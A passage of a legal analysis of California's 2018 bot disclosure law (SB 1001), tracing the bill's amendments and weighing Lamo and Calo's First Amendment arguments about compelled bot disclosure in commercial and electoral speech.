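# Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo on California's 2018 bot disclosure law (SB 1001)

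## What does the California law forbid, and what did Lamo and Calo set out to examine?

California's Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001) forbids people to use an undisclosed bot, an automated online account, to deceive someone in California in order to make a sale or influence a vote. State Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill, Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019 as the first law of its kind in the United States. It is also called the Bolstering Online Transparency Act, the name used in *People v. Robots* (Stricke, 2020). In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) asked whether the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, lets a government force bots to identify themselves. Madeline Lamo was then a fellow at the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, and Ryan Calo was an associate professor at the university's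 law school.

The 2016 presidential election prompted both the law and the article. In *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot*, an interview with Hertzberg, Eaves (2018) reports that bots posted about 3.8 million tweets about the election, 19 percent of the total. Lamo and Calo add that bots linked to Russia retweeted Donald Trump about ten times as often as Hillary Clinton in the months before the vote. In May 2018 Google unveiled Duplex, software that phones restaurants and hairdressers to book appointments and imitates a human caller, including the "ums" and pauses. By that summer Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had called in the New York Times for a rule requiring every bot to identify itself, and the US Senate had its own disclosure bill.

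### The enacted text

The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018) consists of four short sections of the state's Business and Professions Code. The entire prohibition is in one sentence, and anyone bringing a case would have to prove every part of that sentence.

The law applies only to bots, which it defines as automated online accounts that produce "all or substantially all" of their actions or posts without a person. The legislature gave no percentage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the wording because it excludes vacation responders and scheduled tweets. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, opposed the bill over the same wording. It argued that most fraudulent accounts are run by people, such as a worker who manages 100 of them as a full-time job, and that the definition would cover only fully automated systems like Duplex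 or Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay. The law may not cover even Duplex, which makes phone calls, because it applies to accounts "online", meaning on a public-facing website or application. Accounts that are only partly automated are even harder to classify. ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), a guide for business trial lawyers, suggests that a customer service account might not count as a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges.

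The person who uses a bot is liable under the law. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, points out that someone who merely builds one is not. "Person" includes companies, governments and other legal entities, so, read literally, the law treats the posts of a company's bot as the result of a person, namely the company. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, because it would exempt nearly every commercial bot.

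The user must also "communicate or interact" with another person in California. The text does not mention the operator's location, although Hertzberg told Eaves that the law's jurisdiction stops at the state border.

The law requires two mental elements, which summaries tend to merge. The person using the bot must intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity, so the law doesn't cover cases where people mistake an account for human though its user never meant them to. The user must also mislead them for the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". On the natural reading, passing a bot off as human breaks the law only if the pretence serves to deceive people about what the bot is telling them.

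The deception must be intended either to encourage a commercial purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence how someone votes in an election. The law does not cover deception for any other purpose, such as harassment, mischief or general political agitation.

An operator who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under the section, whatever the account posts. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. According to the ABTL guide, a label in the account's name or biography should suffice. Hertzberg's office ran a Twitter bot whose biography began "I AM A BOT". The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because the ban treats disclosure as a defence while the next subsection refers to "the disclosure required by this section". The defence reading fits better because the ban applies only to people with a deceptive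 purpose, so an operator without such a purpose never has to label anything.

The statute imposes no duty on service providers of online platforms, including web hosts and internet service providers, so Twitter does not have to look for bots.

The ban applies to bots "online", a word the statute defines without any minimum audience, so it covers a chatbot on a small shop's website as much as an account on Twitter. The statute separately defines an "online platform" as a site or application with at least 10 million unique monthly US visitors in most of the preceding twelve months. That term appears only in the clause exempting service providers, but it has misled careful readers. EFF concluded that the law "targets large platforms", and the ABTL guide says that bots on retail websites are not covered.

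The mistake is understandable because its source, the Consumers Union letter dated 30 August 2018, quotes a definition of a bot as an account "on an online platform", words that the enacted text lacks. Even the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a superseded definition as existing law in *Bots* (2025), its analysis of a bill to widen the law.

### Three cases

A furniture retailer's website might have a fully automated chat assistant with a woman's name and photograph. The assistant tells a customer in Fresno that it is a person, and everything it tells her about the sofa is true. The retailer has used a bot with the intent to mislead a person in California about the bot's identity in order to sell her something. But it has not deceived her about the content of the communication, so its lawyer would argue that it did not violate SB 1001, and the text of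 the law supports that argument.

A prosecutor could answer that "I am a person" is itself part of the content. Hertzberg's remarks to Eaves give this some support, since he saw the fraud as creating the false impression of "a friend down the street". But a separate phrase in the statute already covers the false identity. If that lie also counted as deceit about content, the content requirement would be redundant, and courts are reluctant to read a statute that way. The narrower reading seems better, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

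Suppose a campaign consultant sets up an automated account that poses as a local nurse. The account tells Californians that a ballot measure would close their county hospital, which the consultant knows is false, and urges them to vote no. This meets every element of SB 1001's prohibition, but small changes would take it outside the law. If the consultant believes the claim, there is no knowing deception. If the account's biography plainly identifies it as a bot, the consultant isn't liable under SB 1001, even though the false claim about the hospital stays up. And if the consultant uses the account to stir up anger about hospitals with no election in mind, there is no attempt to influence a vote.

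Lamo and Calo mention @pentametron, a Twitter account that found and retweeted tweets that happened to scan as iambic verse. Its maker could deliberately hide the automation without violating the statute, because the account sells nothing and seeks no votes. According to the ABTL guide, the same is true of @GreatArtBot, which posted computer-generated pictures. An artist who began selling prints through such an account would have the commercial aim the statute requires, but would not violate the statute unless they also deceived buyers about something in its messages.

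### The law that Lamo and Calo tested

Most of *Regulating Bot Speech* concerns a different, hypothetical statute. It defines a bot as an automated account that interacts socially online, and it requires every such account to indicate clearly that it is automated. It has no test of intent, no mention of sales or votes, and no exception for art, so the poetry bot and the truthful sales assistant would both need labels. Lamo and Calo chose this blanket disclosure law because commentators were calling for one and because, by their account, the US Senate was considering one.

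Lamo and Calo first sort bots into three kinds. Commercial bots answer customer service calls and promote brands, but they also write fake product reviews and make robocalls that claim to come from the tax authorities. An early example was ELLEgirlBuddy, an instant-messaging bot that chatted with teenage girls and steered them to a magazine's website. The site's owners studied the transcripts to learn about their advertising audience.

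Political bots inflate a candidate's follower count, push topics into the trending lists and flood hashtags. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Russian-controlled accounts used the hashtag #guncontrolnow to suggest that gun control would not have helped. Lamo and Calo nonetheless place political bots in a succession of new political media that includes Franklin Roosevelt's radio talks and the first televised presidential debates.

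Creative bots matter most to Lamo and Calo's argument. This category includes jokes, such as an account that splices two news headlines together, as well as art and research. In one experiment, the political scientist Kevin Munger built Twitter bots that posed as black or white men, with varying numbers of followers. When users harassed others with a racial slur, the bots replied that such language hurts real people. Use of the slur fell most sharply when the reply came from a bot that appeared to be a white man with many followers. The experiment could hardly have worked if the bots had been labeled as bots, which the generic law would have required. SB 1001 would not have required labels, because the bots weren't trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

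### Does the First Amendment apply to bots at all?

Lawyers divide free speech disputes into two questions. The first, coverage, is whether the First Amendment applies to a given kind of expression. The second, protection, is whether the First Amendment, where it applies, defeats the particular law. For instance, courts are much more lenient toward false advertising rules than toward rules about political argument, though both concern words.

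Lamo and Calo conclude that the First Amendment likely covers speech by bots, in line with what they call a rough consensus among scholars. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to let legislatures invent new categories of unprotected speech, and in 2011, in a case about violent video games, it held that free speech principles do not change when a new medium appears. Stuart Benjamin argued that a human mind is behind every algorithm. Others argued from people's right to receive information, which may give a bot's readers a claim even where its maker's is weak. Tim Wu would exclude purely functional output, such as a car alarm, but even his narrower view seems to cover posts and tweets. Lamo and Calo add that coverage should not shrink merely because a programmer cannot predict what the bot will post next.

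That last step is now the contested one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's output moves further from any human choice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection builds on her remark. It reasons that an older chatbot with pre-written answers delivers its programmer's message, whereas the makers of a generative model do not determine its words, and it cites several law professors who take a similar view. The committee was answering EFF's objections to a bill under its review, so its analysis is partly advocacy. It concedes that a person who carefully shapes a model's output may still be speaking through it.

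The dispute matters less for SB 1001 than it might seem. *I Smell a Bot* observes that the statute affects both what the bot communicates and the disclosure itself. The bot's user, a person or company with speech rights of its own, must make the disclosure or ensure that the bot does. Even if courts decided that a language model's posts are nobody's speech, ordering its user to announce a fact would still raise a First Amendment question.

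### Compelled speech, content and fit

An order of that kind is compelled speech, a legal requirement to say something the speaker would not otherwise say. American courts allow some compelled speech. Food companies must print nutrition information, and political advertisers must name themselves. But New Hampshire could not make a driver display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. Whether courts uphold a requirement depends largely on the government's reasons and on the setting, and they are most likely to uphold it in commerce.

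A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject matter. The Supreme Court has given the example of a ban on sound trucks only for political speech, which would be content-based even if it treated all parties alike. A limit on the volume of every sound truck would be content-neutral. Courts usually examine content-based laws more strictly. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

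Tailoring is how closely a law's method matches the harm it is supposed to prevent. An overinclusive law restricts more speech than its aim requires, as the generic disclosure law would if it required labels on poetry to stop election fraud. An underinclusive law fails to prevent much of the harm it targets.

Lamo and Calo apply these ideas to the generic law at length and to California's only in passing. They report the California law's passage on page 991 and the narrowing of the bill on page 1008. They use the law as an example of underinclusiveness on page 1017, and on page 1018 they explain why a law limited to commercial and electoral speech needs to be analyzed as compelled speech. In note 226, they add that the law provides no procedure for proving that an account is human without exposing the person behind it. These passages seem to come from different stages of drafting, since the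 law is described as passed on page 991 and as pending on page 1017.

None of Lamo and Calo's descriptions of the law mentions the requirement of deceit about content. On page 991 they write that the law makes it unlawful for bots to engage in marketing or electioneering without disclosure, and in note 226 that it prohibits misleading people about whether a bot is human. Either description would cover the furniture retailer's truthful assistant, which the enacted wording probably does not. So when Lamo and Calo criticise California's law, they are criticising a broader law than the one California adopted.

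## How was the bill narrowed before it passed?

When Hertzberg introduced SB 1001 on 5 February 2018, its text was a placeholder about returning wine to the seller. On 14 March he replaced it with text on bots, which legislators amended four times before the bill passed. CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018), an online record of the bill, includes every version and the committee staff's analyses.

The 21 June amendment made the two biggest cuts. It confined the ban to bots used to influence sales or votes and deleted a set of duties for online platforms. The other amendments mostly changed definitions, and one of them widened the bill considerably.

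| Version | What counted as a bot | Purposes covered | Intent required | Size of an "online platform" | Platform duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Software designed to imitate a human so well that a reasonable person could not tell | Any | To mislead (the text did not specify about what) | 50 million monthly US visitors | Take reports, decide within 72 hours, report "bimonthly" to the Attorney General |
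| 26 April | An online account either automated or designed to mimic a human's account | Any | To mislead about the bot's artificial identity; presumed unless the user disclosed | 50 million | Unchanged |
| 25 May | An online account designed to mimic a human's account | Any | The same, but disclosure created a presumption of innocence | No minimum | Unchanged, except that reports to the Attorney General were due only on request |
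| 21 June | An automated account on an online platform, designed to mimic the account of a person or organisation | Sales and votes | To mislead about artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive about content | No minimum | None |
| 24 August | An automated account whose activity is all, or substantially all, not the result of a person | Sales and votes | Same as June | 10 million | None |

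### How the platform duties would have worked

The March, April and May versions required platforms to give users a way to report accounts they suspected of breaking the law. Platforms had to investigate each report "expeditiously" and decide whether to label the account as a bot or remove it. They also had to send the Attorney General summaries of the reports they received and how they responded. The first two versions required these summaries "bimonthly", presumably meaning every two months.

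The bill counted a response as expeditious if it came within 72 hours of the report. This was technically a safe harbour, since a platform that took five days could still argue that it had responded expeditiously. But staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated it as a "de facto 72 hour limit", and a cautious platform would have done the same.

Suppose a woman tweets about a ballot measure fifty times a day and her opponents report her as a bot. Twitter would have three days to decide whether she is one. It could check her IP address, typing rhythm and mouse movements, but EFF pointed out in a May 2018 blog post that these signs are unreliable, because dictation software or a privacy tool such as Tor can make a human look automated. The bill did not require Twitter to contact her, hear her side or let her appeal. It also set no penalty for a wrong decision,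 so Twitter could have met its obligations by labelling or removing her account after a very brief look.

EFF (2018) had raised this problem on 12 April, in a letter to the first Senate committee to hear the bill. It compared the scheme to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law under which platforms take down material after a copyright complaint. Platforms tend to comply even with absurd complaints to avoid legal trouble, and EFF had seen a would-be Senate candidate and Ecuador's president abuse the system. Supporters of the bill replied that a platform could label an account instead of removing it. EFF answered that people may ignore a human whom a platform has labelled a bot. It also asked how a platform was supposed to recognise a bot if, under the bill's March definition, a reasonable person could not.

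EFF's evidence came from copyright complaints and ordinary content moderation, so it cannot show how often people would have filed false reports about bots. But the incentive to act first and investigate later is plain from the bill's text.

### The bill in the Senate

Eight business groups also opposed the bill, among them the California Chamber of Commerce, the wireless industry association CTIA and the Internet Association. They called it vague, complained that it would burden website operators and slow their sites, and doubted that it would stop bad actors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), a staff analysis for a hearing on 24 April, describes the changes that Hertzberg accepted in response to opponents.

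The April text required the user to intend to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity. But it presumed that intent whenever the user failed to disclose, so in practice SB 1001 differed little from the blanket disclosure law that Lamo and Calo tested. The owner of an unlabeled poetry bot would have had to prove an innocent purpose. The text also exempted companies' bots that talked to customers who had opted in after being told about the automation.

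The April amendment also added a clause, still in the law, that exempts "service providers of online platforms". The bill imposed duties on platforms at the time, so Hertzberg presumably meant to exempt the hosting companies and internet providers that serve them. If so, Twitter has no duty to look for bots today mainly because the legislature deleted the platform duties in June.

The Judiciary Committee's staff considered the bill fairly narrow, partly because only platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors would have to handle reports. A month later the Senate removed that threshold, so every public-facing website and app, even a neighbourhood forum, would have had to take reports and answer them. Senate staff described the amendments of 25 May as a response to opponents' concerns, but none of the analyses explains why the Senate removed the threshold.

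The May definition also no longer mentioned automation. EFF read it as covering parody accounts run by hand, but it did not cover automated posts from fake organisations, such as @Ten_GOP, a Russian-controlled account that posed as the unofficial Twitter feed of Tennessee Republicans. The Senate passed this version on 30 May by 26 votes to 10, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018).

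### EFF and the conference draft

Lamo and Calo had presented a draft of their article, then called "Anonymous Robot Speech", at the We Robot conference at Stanford in April. On 21 May EFF (2018) cited it twice in a letter urging Hertzberg to withdraw the bill until he fixed its constitutional defects. EFF used the draft to argue that worries about the manipulation of consumers or voters do not justify making artists reveal whether a bot is behind their work. It also borrowed the draft's point that artists whose work depends on the audience not knowing this would struggle to convey the same message another way.

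EFF quoted the draft again in its blog post that month. EFF said it did not oppose all labelling and could see a case for targeted rules, such as rules for bots used to persuade people to vote for a politician or ballot measure.

A month later the Assembly limited the bill to sales and votes, which largely met this objection. No source shows that Lamo and Calo's draft caused the change. EFF had already defended poetry bots and satire in its letter of 12 April, which does not cite Lamo and Calo. The Assembly staff who drafted the new wording quoted EFF at length but did not mention either scholar. Lamo and Calo did have some contact with EFF, since they thank it in the published article for engaging with their work.

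### The June amendment

The wording that confines the law to sales and votes came from the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee, in their analysis for a hearing on 19 June. They asked Hertzberg to clarify whether he believed that anything posted through a bot is less trustworthy if readers don't know it is automated, or was worried about people who use bots to deceive, in which case labels would help readers filter out the misleading messages.

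Staff thought the Senate's text handled deception badly. It covered much harmless speech, but it would have allowed someone to use a bot to lie about anything except the bot's artificial identity. It would also have let a bot mislead a company, because the ban protected only human beings.

They assumed that Hertzberg was worried about deception and proposed the prohibition now in the statute, including the requirement of deceit about content. They explained that the offence would be to mislead someone about a bot's identity "in order to deceive that other person about the content of their communication", and described the targets as commercial and political fraud. This supports the narrower reading of the law, under which a retailer's sales bot does not break the law by posing as human if it is otherwise truthful. A court that found the text ambiguous could consider their analysis.

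The same staff suggested replacing the platforms' 72-hour rule with a duty to conduct a reasonable investigation. Platforms would have had to give the account's user a chance to respond before labelling or removing the account, and would have needed the user's consent or a court order to share their records with the Attorney General.

The committee approved the bill with amendments by 7 votes to 1. The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) that appeared two days later omitted the entire section on platform duties. It also omitted the exemption for customers who had opted in and the detailed rules on how to display a disclosure, which had required video notices to stay on screen for at least four seconds.

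The analyses do not identify who decided to delete the platform duties instead of softening them. EFF later wrote that it had worked with Hertzberg's office to remove the bill's dangerous elements. Staff of the next Assembly committee reported that the amendments had ended the business coalition's opposition, apart from remaining concerns about what counts as a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure. EFF and the coalition had both wanted the duties removed, and it is unclear how much each influenced the decision.

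A Senate analysis from late August still lists EFF and all eight business groups as opponents, but the list is probably out of date. The business groups' arguments in it match the Senate's May analysis word for word, and they concern burdens on website operators that the June amendment had removed. The analysis also includes praise from the bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Kids Action, for a reporting system that the bill no longer contained.

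### The August amendment and the final votes

The amendment of 24 August delayed the law until July 2019 and introduced the "all or substantially all" test. It also dropped the words "on an online platform" from the definition of a bot. The phrase is absent from the definition in both the Assembly's analysis of the August version and the text that the governor signed. The deletion is easy to miss in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) as amended that day, because some online copies run the deleted and inserted words together.

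The same amendment added a minimum size of 10 million monthly US visitors to the definition of "online platform," which previously had none. If the phrase had stayed, the ban would have covered only bots on very large sites. Legislators may have removed it to avoid that, or they may have made a drafting mistake. Staff described the changes only as updated definitions and clarifications.

Consumers Union wrote to the legislature on 30 August, the day of the Assembly vote, asking it to delay the bill until the next session. It objected that the bill would not cover accounts run partly by people, a criticism that applied most strongly to the August text. The April and May versions could have covered fake accounts run by hand, and the June version required an "automated" account without specifying how much automation was enough. Consumers Union wanted the bill to focus on "artificial amplification",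 meaning the use of fake accounts to make a post or person look more popular, whether or not software ran them.

Consumers Union also opposed the final bill because it did not require platforms to act. Twitter's efforts against bots were voluntary, its programming tools made bots easy to create, and it earned advertising money when people viewed and shared posts, including those from fake accounts. EFF and the business groups had earlier criticized the Senate's bill for requiring too much of platforms.

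The Assembly passed the bill that day by 64 votes to 14. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 31 August by 32 votes to 7, six more votes in favour than the broader bill had received in May.

### Lamo and Calo on the narrowing

Lamo and Calo report in a single sentence that the Assembly limited the bill to commercial bots and bots seeking to influence an election, citing the text of 21 June. They do not discuss the deletion of the platform duties in the same amendment. This is surprising, since one of their main worries is that disclosure laws could provide "scaffolding" for censorship by private companies. A duty to label or remove reported accounts within three days would have been a good example.

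Lamo and Calo do favour the Assembly's general approach. They call it "the wiser course" to regulate particular types of bots, such as commercial or electioneering ones, and to justify each rule separately.

Lamo and Calo were less positive about the result in a July 2018 essay for BuzzFeed News, published after the June amendment. They noted that an early version had applied to all bots and that later ones covered only commercial or electoral speech. But they argued that it would be very difficult to tell which speech encourages a purchase or seeks to influence a vote, and that government overreach seemed likely. Calo repeated the concern after the law passed, in a press article excerpted on Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*. He asked whether people who run political bots, or bots with any connection to commerce, would be "chilled" (deterred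 from speaking).

The boundaries of commercial and electoral speech are hard to draw, and some operators may well hold back if they are unsure. But neither statement accounts for the requirement of deceit about content, which had been in the bill since June. An operator whose bot unexpectedly starts praising a candidate is not knowingly deceiving anyone, so on the natural reading of the law he is unlikely to be liable, even if the post counts as an attempt to influence a vote.

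In the essay, Lamo and Calo suggested that platforms might deal with bots better than a statute could. The First Amendment restrains the government but lets private companies set their own rules, and platforms may be better placed to address the combined effect of many accounts. Browser extensions and platform settings could also help users filter out unwanted bot posts. Twitter had already acted in February 2018, when it banned automated posting of near-identical content across many accounts.

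Voluntary action is a weak remedy because platforms profit from activity on their sites. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned in April that social media companies depend on having many active users, which gives them a "perverse incentive" to ignore bots. Lamo and Calo partly acknowledged this, suggesting that government might do more good by holding platforms accountable for neglecting the problem. They did not mention that the legislature had just deleted the bill's only provisions for doing so, or explain what form accountability should take. A duty to act against coordinated networks might have avoided EFF's objection to hasty decisions about individual accounts, but no version of SB 1001 included such a duty.

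## Does limiting the law to sales and elections justify forced disclosure?

Lamo and Calo think it probably does. They write that disclosure laws confined to marketing or elections would "likely be facially constitutional" if they did not favour a viewpoint. A facially constitutional law is valid as written, even if some uses of it are not. In a footnote, they say they are assuming, for that part of the argument, that electoral speech can be separated from other political speech. The assumption matters because their reasoning supports California's rule on sales much better than its rule on votes.

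### Why a narrower law fits better

A state can defend a law that burdens speech by arguing that it regulates only the time, place or manner of that speech. In 1989, for example, the Supreme Court let New York City require bands in Central Park to use the city's sound system. Such a rule must not depend on the content of the speech, must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and must leave speakers ample other ways to communicate. A law that compels speech also needs a justification. In both cases, Lamo and Calo ask what harm the state wants to prevent and whether a label prevents it without burdening much other speech.

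A blanket disclosure law is hard to justify because no single harm is common to all bots. Lamo and Calo say the legislature would need a "Frankenstein's monster" of separate justifications, and would have to add another each time somebody found a new use for bots.

Lamo and Calo use @MagicRealismBot to show what forced disclosure could harm. The Twitter account posts ideas for magical realist stories and, they say, may or may not be automated. An artist can build a work around that doubt. A label would destroy the effect, and the artist could hardly recreate it on a billboard or in a signed essay. By contrast, a company whose bot must carry a label can still advertise in other ways.

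Lamo and Calo prefer separate rules for particular kinds of bots, each tied to a specific harm. But a law limited to sales and votes is content-based, so California can't defend SB 1001 as a rule about the manner of speaking and has to justify it as compelled speech.

Two defences of the law try to avoid that consequence. In a 2019 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jamie Williams, then a lawyer at EFF, called SB 1001 a possible template for other states. She argued that it targets the bots that prompted it and leaves parodists and artists alone, and she quoted Lamo and Calo's point about artists who have no other channel. But she applied the test for time, place and manner rules, which Lamo and Calo think does not apply to a law like this. She also cited a limit to large platforms in the law's favour, but the enacted ban has no such limit.

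*I Smell a Bot* argues that the law regulates a method of speaking, since no opinion exempts a bot's user from it. That shows only that the law is viewpoint-neutral, not that it is content-neutral under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court decision on which Lamo and Calo rely. Lamo and Calo have the stronger argument here, as *I Smell a Bot* itself concedes that the law does not burden bots whose messages don't concern commerce or politics.

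Lamo and Calo are less clear about what follows from limiting the law to sales and elections. They call the law of compelled speech "something of a hodgepodge". How strictly a court examines a requirement depends on the setting, so the sales and election parts of California's ban would probably face different tests.

### Bots that sell

The main precedent for commercial disclosures is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The US Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to disclose such facts if the requirement is "reasonably related" to preventing deception. Lamo and Calo attribute the decision to Ohio's highest court, although their footnote cites the US Supreme Court's decision.

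*Central Hudson* (1980) sets a stricter test for laws that restrict commercial speech. Courts first ask whether the speech is lawful and not misleading, because a state may ban misleading advertising. If it is, the restriction must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

Lamo and Calo find it reasonable under these tests to require commercial bots to disclose that they are bots. They compare this to the Federal Trade Commission's rule that celebrities must disclose when a company is paying them to endorse its product online. Consumer protection is also a well-established government interest.

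The article describes limits to *Zauderer*. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about graphic warnings on cigarette packs. One treated them as information, while the other thought they forced tobacco companies to tell people to quit. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make pregnancy centres tell patients about abortion services. A statement that an account is automated is easier to defend than the cigarette warnings or the abortion notice, because it gives a plain, neutral fact about the seller.

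Lamo and Calo also think that a label is unlikely to detract from a seller's message, but they offer no evidence for this. Williams points out that supporters of labels hope the labels will reduce a bot's influence. Kevin Munger's Twitter experiment gives some reason to expect an effect, since how well the same words worked depended on who appeared to be saying them, but Munger never told anyone that the accounts were bots.

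A large effect on sales would not necessarily help the seller in court. If customers decide not to buy when they learn that they are talking to software, the fact was evidently important to them. They may also be unable to discover it themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill to widen SB 1001, cites a study of 1,000 people in which most could not tell a bot's social media posts from a human's. The study supports the case for disclosure, but it isn't evidence that disclosure protects people.

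A different weakness of SB 1001's commercial half is that it may add very little. Lamo and Calo's first recommendation is to use existing law, updated where necessary, before passing new laws about bots. California already had general statutes against fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. Since SB 1001 applies only when the bot's user knowingly deceives people about the content of a message, most sales pitches that violate it would probably violate those statutes too.

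### Bots that seek votes

The law's election provision adds more than its sales provision because consumer law does not cover lies told to win votes. It also affects political speech, which American courts protect most strongly.

The state has a substantial interest in fair elections. Lamo and Calo accept that this interest can be a compelling reason to make bots identify themselves while they are electioneering, and the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on campaign advertisements in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). But this reason covers only elections, so the state would need another one to require disclosure from a bot that argues about abortion or gun control in general.

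Lamo and Calo cite two cases to show how hard it is to separate election speech from other speech. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "political" clothing in polling places, largely because officials had no workable way to decide what counted. *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007) concerned advertisements that an anti-abortion group wanted to run shortly before an election, urging people to contact their senators about blocked judicial nominees. The Court held that the government could treat an advertisement as electioneering only if the sole reasonable reading was an appeal to vote for or against a candidate.

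SB 1001's phrase "to influence a vote in an election" is narrower than "political", but whether it applies depends on the purpose of the person using the bot. Suppose a bot posing as a retired teacher falsely accuses a state senator of taking bribes, eight months before a primary, and never mentions voting. The person using it might be trying to defeat her or to pressure her over a bill. In *Wisconsin Right to Life*, Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the lead opinion, rejected a test based on the speaker's intent, partly because it would deter people from speaking about issues. An opponent of SB 1001 could use that reasoning against the law's election provision.

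SB 1001 requires knowing deception, which makes the problem much smaller. The group in the Wisconsin case could have spread its advertisements through undisclosed bots without violating the law if it believed they were true. The unclear border therefore matters mostly to people who are lying, though an honest operator may still worry that a prosecutor won't believe him.

*I Smell a Bot* argues that the election half of the law invites strict scrutiny but predicts that the whole law will survive, because courts have long accepted disclosure as a mild remedy for deception in politics. A bot's user has to disclose only that the account is a bot, which is less than political advertisers must do, since they have to name themselves.

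The comment presents *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) as a useful precedent for the law's opponents, but it misdescribes the case. It says North Carolina made charity fundraisers disclose donors' names, and distinguishes SB 1001 as less onerous. The state actually made professional fundraisers tell people what share of past collections had gone to charity. The Supreme Court struck this down, but added in a footnote that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. Like a bot label, that disclosure gives a fact about the speaker, so *Riley* helps California more than the comment suggests.

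The comment suggests dropping the law's election provision and expanding its commercial provision to cover bots that seek web traffic. It argues that much political disinformation exists to earn advertising money, citing the fake news sites run from Macedonia in 2016. With this change, prosecutors would no longer have to prove an intent to sway votes.

This would probably make the law harder to defend. Lamo and Calo note that commercial speech, in the legal sense, is speech that proposes a commercial transaction. A joke bot that links to a page with advertisements does not propose one, so a court might not apply the lenient commercial speech tests to it. The law would also not cover a Russian government account that wanted influence rather than advertising revenue, although such accounts were the reason for the bill.

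### Harms that a label does not reach

Lamo and Calo criticize California's law most directly for being underinclusive. Political bots do much of their harm through their numbers, and labeling them does not reduce those numbers.

If 10,000 automated accounts follow a candidate and every biography says "I am a bot", the candidate's page still shows a follower count that is 10,000 too high, and only people who open those biographies learn that the accounts are bots. Labels are also easy to miss when bots push a topic into the trending list or bury a hashtag under nonsense. Lamo and Calo question whether the restriction achieves the state's aim, because the remedy does not match the harm.

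The enacted wording makes the gap wider than Lamo and Calo say. A bot that follows an account or reposts a true statement may not deceive anyone about the content of a communication, so on the narrower reading it would not need a label. It misleads people about how many others follow the account or share the statement, and the statute does not mention that kind of deception.

How much this matters in court depends on what California says the law is for. Legislatures may usually address only part of a problem, but in the 2011 case on California's video game law, the Supreme Court said that leaving much of a harm untouched can raise doubts about the state's real motive. If California claimed to be preventing manipulation like that seen in 2016, it would struggle to explain why the law does so little about amplification. It would do better to claim the narrower aim that Assembly staff described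 when they drafted the ban, which was to stop people using bots for commercial and political fraud.

Williams agrees that labels can do little about the larger problem. They will not stop foreign governments from spreading divisive posts or people from exploiting platforms' recommendation systems, which can be done without bots. She sees this as a reason to expect less of labelling laws and to look to privacy rules and competition among platforms, but she does not think it makes the laws unconstitutional.

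Lamo and Calo's criticism is also in tension with their later warning that labels would make bot speech "searchable and sortable", so that platforms could block all of it. If platforms can sort labelled bots, they can also leave them out of follower counts and trending lists, which would prevent much of the harm bots cause through their numbers. SB 1001 does not require platforms to do this, nor does it require disclosures to be machine-readable. Still, labels could be more useful against mass manipulation than the criticism implies.

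### Is the law compelled speech at all?

Lamo and Calo classify SB 1001 as compelled speech because they read it as ordering bots to identify themselves. The enacted text forbids a kind of deception and offers disclosure as a defence. Someone who uses a bot to sell furniture can comply by labelling the bot, but he can also comply without saying anything he would not otherwise say, either by not passing the bot off as human or by telling the truth about the furniture.

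Despite its stray reference to a "required" disclosure, the statute therefore looks more like a fraud law with a safe harbour than a nutrition labelling rule, which applies to every food company, however honest. Cautious companies may label all their bots to avoid disputes about intent, but choosing to do so burdens them less than being ordered to.

The classification helps California most in commerce. Fraud and misleading advertising have little or no First Amendment protection, and *I Smell a Bot* argues that the commercial half of the law probably falls into that category but the election half probably does not. It adds that an intent requirement does not by itself exempt a law from constitutional review. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices refused to treat false statements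 as unprotected merely because they were false. California would have to show that deceiving voters with a disguised bot causes more definite harm than the lie in *Alvarez*. It probably could, but a court would still examine the law closely.

Courts also do not review a ban on speech more leniently than an order to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California repeated that the Constitution draws no significant distinction between compelled speech and compelled silence. It ruled for X Corp., which had challenged a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech.

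SB 1001 also fits poorly as a fraud law, a problem Lamo and Calo do not discuss. If voters believe a lie about a hospital closure, the label does not correct the lie, and the law does not apply if a person types the same post. Assembly staff hoped labels would help readers filter out such messages, but that depends on readers noticing the label and trusting the post less because of it. *I Smell a Bot* argues that transparency is unlikely to be enough in the long term because it leaves individuals to protect themselves from something that only platforms can control.

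### The attempt to cover every purpose

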